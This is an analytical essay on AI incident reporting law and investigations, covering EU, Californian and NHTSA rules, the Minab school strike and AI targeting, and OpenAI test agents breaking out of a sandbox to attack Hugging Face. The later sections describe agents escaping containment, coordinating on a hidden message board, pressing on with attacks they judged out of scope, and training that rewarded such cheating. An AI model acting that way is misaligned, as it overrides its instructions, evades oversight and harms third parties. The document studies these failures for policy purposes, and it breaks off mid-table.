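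Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. A working reporting system would already have given it much of that information. The scope of the duty is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

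### Why American law may not have required a report

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
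- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't require an injury, but it has other conditions.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply this definition to the Hugging Face break-in for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. There were no physical injuries and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They take its conditions in turn:

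1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and went after the answers to their own test, but they may simply have used every means available. The public facts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
2. The behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, but apparently not whether they would attack a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
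3. The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

A report is due only if all three conditions hold. If a company's lawyers put the chances at 70%, 80% and 40%, and the three judgments are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is about 22% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4), even though two of the conditions are probably met. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often needs an investigation to know whether these conditions hold, and the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

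A company that reports an incident must tell California why the incident qualifies. That explanation is close to an admission, so a cautious lawyer will hesitate before filing the report. The state otherwise requires little more than the date and a short description, so it would not learn how secure the test environment was, what instructions OpenAI had given the agents, or how long the company took to notice the incident.

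Other states have copied the definition. New York's RAISE Act originally used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers replaced them with California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315. Companies therefore have one test to follow instead of three, but all three laws now have the same gap.

Arnold and Llerena want reports about events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a safety or security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also let agencies update the definition and demand further details. These changes would have caught the Hugging Face break-in. But "unexpected" and "failure" are judgments too, and the developer would make them first. For example, a company could say an escape attempt was not unexpected because it had always known its agents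 might try.

### A trigger that does not mention fault

In 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Its Standing General Order covers driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, and automated driving systems, which do not. Broadly, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. The June 2025 amendment extended the deadline for these reports from one day to five. For automated driving systems, companies also send monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

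Under a fault-neutral trigger, observable facts create the duty to report, and nobody has to judge the cause first. If a drunk driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash can go into the same database as one in which a robotaxi runs over a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to report even if it thinks its system was not at fault.

The 30-second window covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system hands control back a moment before impact. If NHTSA counted only systems that were on at the moment of the crash, a company could avoid reporting these cases by truthfully saying that a human was driving. The window includes them without requiring NHTSA to decide whether the late handover was to blame.

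Fault-neutral crash counts are easy to misread as a ranking of how dangerous each company's cars are. NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems over about ten months. Teslas were involved in 273 and Hondas in 90. The agency also listed 130 crashes with automated driving systems, 62 of them involving Waymo. It warned that the figures did not account for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had driven.

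An invented example shows how wrong such a table can be. Company A reports 200 crashes in 100 million miles, and it learns of every crash because its cars transmit data automatically. Company B reports 50 crashes in 20 million miles, but it relies on customers to report them and learns of only half of its crashes.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crashes | 200 | 50 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 2.5 |
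| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |

Company B's cars crash two and a half times as often as Company A's, even though Company A has four times as many reports. Uneven detection is also a problem, because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the mobile network, while some other manufacturers depend more on complaints. Even the correct crash rate doesn't show who was at fault, since one company's cars may drive mostly in crowded cities where other drivers hit them.

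People can also wrongly assume that a system played no part in a crash that is missing from the data. A system that switched off 40 seconds before a crash may have left the driver unable to avoid it, but the crash would not be included. Investigators can use the reports to decide which crashes to look at, but they need vehicle data, police reports and comparable figures for human drivers before they can conclude more.

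### Could AI agents and chatbots have such a trigger?

A similar rule for coding agents might require a report whenever an agent had changed a live system in the hour before an outage of more than four hours. The AWS outage would have qualified if, as the *Financial Times* reported, Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon could have written "user error, not AI" in its report, but a regulator would have known about the event within days and could have asked for the log while it still existed. The causal rules would probably not have covered the outage, because the European Commission's draft requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, and California's definition requires injury, catastrophe or deception.

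For a developer testing its own models, the observable fact that triggers a report could be an unauthorised connection from the test environment to an outside computer. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive.

Reporting rules are harder to write for chatbots because so many people use them. If a service has 100 million weekly users and their suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, about 10,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anybody. A law that required a report whenever someone died by suicide within a week of using a chatbot would therefore make it hard to find the cases in which the chatbot mattered, and the company would not hear of most of the deaths anyway. A better law would require a report only when the company has learned of the death and the person had discussed suicide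 with the chatbot in the previous month. This would exclude most of the coincidences while still leaving the cause open.

Any trigger also depends on somebody noticing the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A duty that begins when a company "becomes aware" of an event rewards companies that monitor less closely, so these rules would also need minimum standards for monitoring.

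### Reports to NASA

Aviation has a second reporting channel for people who would not report themselves to a regulator. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding and had told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, it soon handed the programme to NASA, which has no such power.

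Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA cannot use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will generally waive the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within 10 days, acted inadvertently and had a clean record for the past five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

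By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* credits it with uncovering information that no other source had. It is especially good at collecting near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A law that requires reports only of serious harm would miss nearly all such incidents.

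NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System could not settle a dispute over a particular accident. Its protection excludes accidents, and nobody can go back to the witness once NASA has removed the names. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. The archive can show that others had encountered the same hazard before, which matters in a political dispute because people often end up arguing about whether anyone had been warned. But it can show only that a warning reached NASA, not that a particular minister or manager read it.

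The aviation reporting system is difficult to copy. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme, as unions do for some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. An AI version would probably need a law to protect employees who report. The reports should also go to a body that doesn't approve AI products, since a regulator may prefer not to collect evidence that makes it look bad.

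### Too many reports, damaged reputations and lawsuits

In its draft, the European Commission defends its narrow definition by saying that a broader one would bring authorities reports that need no action. This is a reasonable worry. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and this makes the data harder to combine. But a regulator can also filter reports after they arrive. Arnold and Llerena want detailed reports but flexible deadlines. A company still containing an incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later, and many less urgent events could wait for a periodic report. For the first notice, a regulator would probably learn more from a short factual form with a broad trigger than from a long causal questionnaire that few companies ever have to complete.

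Companies also fear that a report will link their product to a death before anyone has shown a connection. The Commission tries to reassure them by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. California goes further and exempts reports from public records requests. NHTSA publishes its crash data but has let companies withhold some details, including the written account of the crash. Secrecy prevents unfair headlines, but it also prevents outsiders from checking either side's story once a dispute becomes public. A regulator could instead publish the date, the system, the type of harm and the amount of use, mark the cause as undetermined, and update the entry when an investigation ends.

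Lawsuits are the most serious obstacle to reporting, because a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Full immunity would be unfair to victims, who may have no other evidence. A narrower rule would keep the report itself out of court but let both sides use the logs, settings and messages it was based on. A company could then report promptly without the report being used against it in court, and a victim could still prove a case from the original records.

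These duties fall mainly on companies. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes, and the state laws cover frontier developers but not the agencies that use their models. When a government operation goes wrong, the first official account of the cause usually comes from that same government.

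## When an organisation investigates itself: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. The United States almost certainly fired them, and appears to have been aiming at a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon investigated its own strike but had not published its report by mid-October. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

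The death toll is uncertain too. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg's figure, repeated in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), is more than 150 dead, 123 of them children. Some of the spread probably comes from careless copying, since 168 appears in some accounts as the total and in others as the number of children.

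### Iran, then outdated data

President Trump suggested that Iran or "somebody else" might be responsible for the strike, according to a ProPublica article that Newswav republished. Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* reported in March that the administration attributed it to Iranian forces. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was more careful, telling *60 Minutes* on 8 March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians".

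By then the evidence suggested otherwise. According to ProPublica, within days of the strike open-source investigators had found video showing that an American-made Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. Reuters reported that US investigators thought the US was probably responsible, and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited that report on 8 March.

Three days later, several newsrooms published the military's preliminary findings. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted by Futurism. The *Washington Post*, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, added that the school was on the American target list. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman,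 Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. When reporters asked Trump about the findings, he said he did not know about them.

All these accounts relied on unnamed officials, but they were consistent with one another and with the satellite images and videos that The New York Times (2026) had examined itself. Trump's account had no such support. Blaming Iran was also an extreme version of the unrelated-cause attribution, because if Iran had fired the missiles, nobody would have needed to ask about American data, officers or AI. As late as July, the administration had not directly accepted responsibility, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school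 site.

### Why suspicion fell on Claude

While the administration blamed Iran, many of its critics blamed AI, particularly Anthropic's language model, Claude. Lawfare traces this to timing. The strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so people were already thinking about Claude and the military. They had also recently read that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, though neither story was evidence about the Minab strike.

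American planners in the Iran campaign used the Maven Smart System, which the technology company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. It can suggest targets, rank them and help choose weapons. Claude works inside Maven, scanning and summarising documents. Officials told the *New York Times* that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. But *The Decoder* writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

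Both descriptions could be accurate if officers turned Claude's suggestions into targets themselves. Neither shows that the school was among the suggestions. Any logs of what officers asked Claude are presumably on classified military systems, where the public, and quite possibly Anthropic, could not read them.

On 18 March came the most confident claim in the other direction. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The argument has three steps:

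1. The compound was probably a "deliberate target", chosen long in advance and kept on a list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.
2. Human analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They also missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.
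3. An AI system would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

The first two steps fit the preliminary findings well. They make it unlikely that an AI system discovered the site and mistook it for a base. But much of the article describes what normally happens. For instance, reviewers would usually have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked.

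The third step is the weakest. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and comparing two photographs of the same building is easier than identifying an object from scratch. But they are still a reason to test the software before accepting that it would have noticed the school.

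The Pentagon's investigators had not ruled out AI either. Officials had told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, but on 31 March, two weeks after Albergotti's article, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

### The missed warnings

Leaks about why nobody had corrected the outdated data began in July. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the story and adds that, according to the sources, ignoring the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

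In August, the *Los Angeles Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unread and the military's systems did not share information.

Bloomberg published the fullest account on 20 September, based on interviews with officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it for a newsletter that openly opposes the administration. By 2017, walls separated the school from the military compound, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

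American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Staff used Maven to do in minutes work that had once taken hours. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. No official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

In this account, people trusted software to perform a check that it did not perform. The account does not include the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. That claim appears in an AI-generated summary on the OECD's page *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), which dates from March, six months before Bloomberg's report. Headlines have further blurred the difference. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon "blames AI", but the text below it lists three failures. The French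 headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents AI as the origin of the strike, but the article's summary says only that overuse of Maven contributed.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it gave Maven the ability to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies that humans had missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission. The change shows that the check was technically possible, but a company can sensibly add a safeguard it never had a duty to provide. American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them.

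The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also have yet to be reconciled. CNN's sources say staff ignored a software warning to check old intelligence, while Bloomberg's say staff expected a warning from Maven that never came. The accounts may describe different programmes. They may also describe different kinds of warning, such as a general reminder that an entry is old and an alert that a particular building now looks like a school. Officers who dismissed a warning would be more clearly at fault than officers who waited for one that the software was never built to give.

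### Stale data, human error and reliance on AI

The published accounts agree that an American missile hit the school, that the database was years out of date, and that people had several opportunities to notice. They leave open whether Maven or Claude played any part in proposing the site, what Maven displayed about it, and how much the staff cuts mattered.

The but-for test shows that the reported events fit "stale data", "human error" and "reliance on AI" alike, although commentators have often presented these as rival explanations.

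| Reported factor | Usual label | Would the strike have happened without it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database still listed the school's site as military | Stale data | Very probably not |
| The analyst's note never reached that database | Stale data, human error | Probably not |
| Officials ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Human error | Probably not, since images from 2018 showed a school |
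| Staff relied on Maven to vet targets quickly | Reliance on AI | Unclear |
| Few civilian-harm staff remained | Staff cuts | Unclear |

Old data can lead to a missile strike only if somebody leaves it uncorrected and somebody acts on it without checking. Relying on AI is one way of failing to check, so it is a kind of human error. An official could therefore truthfully call the strike a human error while knowing that Maven was central to that error. In the terms used for other AI incidents, the published evidence points to deployment fault. There is little public evidence of model fault, because nobody has shown that Maven or Claude did anything they were not designed to do.

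Whether AI was a but-for cause depends on what the military would have done without it. The argument for a cause unrelated to AI is that the compound had been on the list for years, and that American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on maps that did not show its new location.

The case against Maven is that it sped up targeting. Suppose that without it, planners could have prepared only 400 of the 1,000 targets for the first day. The other 600 would have been left off that day's list, and officers might have looked at them again before the next one. If planners considered the naval base urgent, the school would have been in the first 400 even without Maven, though each target might have received more attention. Only the planning records could show which group the school would more likely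 have been in.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) was right in May to call AI's role in the strike unclear, and Bloomberg's report has only partly changed that. The lawyers writing for Lawfare make the more practical argument that the problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. They are right about prevention, because updating the database and enforcing the re-checks would protect civilians whatever software was used. But a process that lets one system replace hours of human review has AI in its design, so fixing the process would mean deciding what Maven may be trusted to check.

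### The office that was cut

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths by mapping where civilians were, studying risks before an attack and investigating afterwards. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration dismantled most of the programme in 2025. *Hegseth ignored military officials when he slashed offices that limit risk* reports that senior officers had objected, including General Erik Kurilla, then head of CENTCOM, and General C.Q. Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

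Sources differ on the size of the cuts. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, some part-time, and that CENTCOM kept one of 16 staff, although it had said it needed at least nine. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads CENTCOM, told Congress that nine of ten people had moved to other work (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In May, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department "may not comply with its civilian casualties and harm policy" (American Courant, 2026). By then the programme's steering committee had not met since December 2024.

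Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. Suppose, for illustration, that a full team could have reviewed 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets and would have recognised a school in 90% of the cases it reviewed. On those figures, it would have had an 18% chance of stopping the Minab strike, so the cuts probably made no difference there. But if the list had contained ten mistakes as serious as this one, a full team would have been expected to catch about two of them. A cut can therefore be a bad decision that leads to more deaths over a campaign without being a but-for cause of any particular death that an investigator examines.

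The cuts had a second effect that is easier to establish. The offices that Hegseth reduced also investigated civilian deaths, so the Pentagon lost much of its specialist staff for this kind of inquiry just before it needed them.

### Months of delay

CNN describes the formal inquiry as an "independent investigation". It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In April they submitted their findings to CENTCOM, whose officers had created the coordinates. Even if the investigators were independent of the people they interviewed, they had to give their findings to a command that those findings might embarrass.

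In May, Cooper told a House committee that the inquiry was "coming to the end" and promised to publish an unclassified version. A month later, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) said the inquiry was in its final stages. In July, an official told CNN that the military had needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is a good reason to take longer, particularly if investigators had to trace who handled a database entry over a decade. But CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

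More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how the military was using AI in Iran. Another group of lawmakers later sent 20 questions about the civilian-harm programme and the department's failure to cooperate with the inspector general, with a deadline of 9 July. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

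On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. No release since the election is known. Until the report is released, nobody outside the government can compare the press accounts of AI's role with what the investigators wrote.

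If Bloomberg's account of the findings is right, the investigators were willing to implicate their superiors. They accepted American responsibility early, while the president was blaming Iran, and listed cuts that Hegseth had ordered among the causes. Self-investigation failed when it came to publishing the report, because the official whose decision it criticises also controlled when it was released. Releasing it before the vote would have helped the Democrats who had been asking about those cuts. Hegseth's office may have had other reasons for waiting, such as protecting intelligence sources, but an unclassified version was supposed to solve that problem.

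The Pentagon also had an interest in what the report said about Maven. In March, soon after the strike and long before the inquiry was finished, the department made the system a "programme of record", which gives it a secure place in future budgets. A finding against Maven would have called that decision into question.

Delay affects which explanations people come to believe. Officials leak what they know or what suits them, and months can pass between leaks. In March the public heard that humans were to blame, and in September it heard that reliance on AI was to blame. Readers could easily take the later report as a reversal, although it mostly added to the earlier one. People also speculate during the gaps. By July, Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* was asking whether xAI's chatbot Grok had helped to kill the children. Releasing the findings in stages, starting with the facts about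 the missile and the database, would have left less room for misreading and speculation.

### The explosion on USS Iowa

An older inquiry by the US military failed in a different way. On 19 April 1989, an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* killed 47 sailors during an exercise near Puerto Rico. The propellant, the powder that fires the shell, ignited while the crew was loading it and the gun was still open.

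The Navy put Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who had commanded one of the *Iowa*'s sister ships, in charge of the investigation. In September 1989 it announced that Clayton Hartwig, a sailor who had died in the explosion, had most probably caused it on purpose by placing some kind of detonator among the powder bags. The Navy relied mainly on a psychological profile of Hartwig, which the FBI had drawn up from interviews and papers, and on traces of foreign material on the shell, which Navy technicians took for the remains of a chemical detonator. The Navy also said it had ruled out an accident because its tests showed that the powder was stable.

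This conclusion was convenient for the Navy, because if Hartwig was a murderer, the guns were safe, the powder was good and the officers who ran the turret bore little blame. Hartwig could not reply, but his family and several members of Congress objected strongly. A House subcommittee called the inquiry an "investigative failure", and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Congress's auditors to review it. The auditors turned to Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons and was not part of the Navy.

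Sandia's scientists checked both parts of the Navy's technical case. They found that the foreign material could have come from ordinary sources, such as seawater and the fluids used to clean and lubricate the guns, so it was not evidence of a detonator. They then looked at how the powder could have ignited by accident. Each bag contained a layer of loose pellets that loaders used to adjust its weight. Small-scale experiments suggested that the pellets could break and set off the powder if this layer held only a few of them and the mechanical rammer pushed the bags against the shell too hard and too fast.

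Sandia asked the Navy to try this with full-size bags. The Navy dropped weights onto stacks of them to imitate a fast ram. Nothing happened in the first 17 attempts, but the stack exploded on the eighteenth, on 24 May 1990. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation.

As with re-running an AI model, a few clean tests prove little. If the true chance of an explosion in each test was one in 18, a team that stopped after five would have seen none about 75% of the time. The Navy had relied on clean results from its own earlier tests, which had not reproduced the conditions that made the pellets dangerous. An investigator who stops looking for an accidental cause after a few clean tests will tend to blame a person instead.

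In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, announced that there was no clear and convincing proof that Hartwig or anyone else had caused the explosion deliberately, and apologised to Hartwig's family. The Navy said it could not determine the exact cause. It never accepted Sandia's view that a fast ram was a likely explanation, because the two disagreed about how hard the rammer had pushed the bags. The outside tests showed that an accident was physically possible, though they did not establish what had happened in the turret. That was enough to defeat the argument against Hartwig, which depended on ruling out an accident. The tests also revealed a danger to every crew that used the same guns, which the Navy had no reason to look for while it believed in sabotage.

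At Minab, the equivalent would be to give outsiders the target file and the version of Maven as they were on 28 February. They could see what an officer would have seen, whether any alert appeared, and whether the image-comparison software would have detected the playground. They could repeat the test on other outdated entries to find out how often the software detects them, which would also protect people living near future targets.

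This would work only if the military kept the records. In March a spokesperson, answering questions about a different deadly strike, told the monitoring group Airwars that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). If that is also true of Minab, even an independent laboratory with full access might be able to establish only what Maven could have shown the officers, and would have to rely on their memories for what it did show them.

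## When a company invites outside investigators: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, and the researchers published a long report five weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. OpenAI was far more open than the Pentagon has been about the Minab strike, but the investigation's terms left out most questions about OpenAI's own conduct.

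### How the break-in came to light

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. From 8 July, some agents got onto the internet and used a shared internal service as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

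The known damage was limited. Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, and staff soon found files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

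It is unusually clear who did it, because two companies with different interests held separate records that matched. People have since argued about why the agents did it and who should have stopped them.

### Six explanations

OpenAI had trained the models, set them the test and built the environment, so it could not blame an outside user or deployer. It mentioned previously unknown flaws in another company's software and impossible tasks in a test that others had designed. It also described "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But it published a good deal of evidence against itself as well.

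Headlines called the agents "rogue", which implies a fault in the model. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word, saying that the agent had cheated to get its job done. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious aims of its own.

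The detailed reports that followed mostly support Hobbhahn. The instructions told each agent to use only one particular flaw. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and one added that it should go on anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright, and found none that tried to alert a human. Agents on the board did receive requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions, but the agents' behaviour was still plainly one of the causes.

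A second explanation is that OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case the company later found in its training records, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent reached the original through a gap in the set-up and copied it, and the training rewarded the result. Over one training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work in groups, and some of that training took place while agents were already using an earlier message board.

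This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But the evidence is a correlation the company found in its own records. To show that the rewards caused the attack, someone would have to train a similar model without them and give it the same test.

The third explanation is that some tasks were impossible. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other task to be discussed there. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents on hard tasks ran for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. Still, the link is too strong to dismiss. An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another way to pass, but not why it would break into another company instead of giving up.

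OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing is normal. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

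That is a large effect, but it is less reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents take a test and each has a 5% chance of attacking something it should not, about 1,000 will do so. If the chance were a hundred times lower, the expected number would still be 10, and at least one agent would almost certainly try. Ten agents would probably achieve much less than 1,000, since the agents in July depended heavily on one another's discoveries, but the company still could not rely on good behaviour alone to keep its agents contained.

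The fifth explanation is weak containment, and here OpenAI's own timeline is damaging:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
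- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the service. The next day OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.
- OpenAI closed that hole, told the supplier, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found a different hole the next day.

Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test appeared to be neither well sealed nor well monitored, and Saxe thought OpenAI should have physically cut it off from other networks. Better containment is the change most certain to have protected Hugging Face, because an agent with no route to the internet cannot attack anyone on it, whatever its training or task, so containment should be fixed first. That doesn't excuse the models' behaviour, which matters much more for the many customers who want agents that can use the internet.

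The sixth explanation, corporate negligence, uses the same facts but adds a claim about what OpenAI should have known. It came mainly from public officials.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, which did most of the reading.

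The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July and listed seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. The dates also excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's research systems on 19 July.

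| Explanation | Could the outside investigators examine it? |
| --- | --- |
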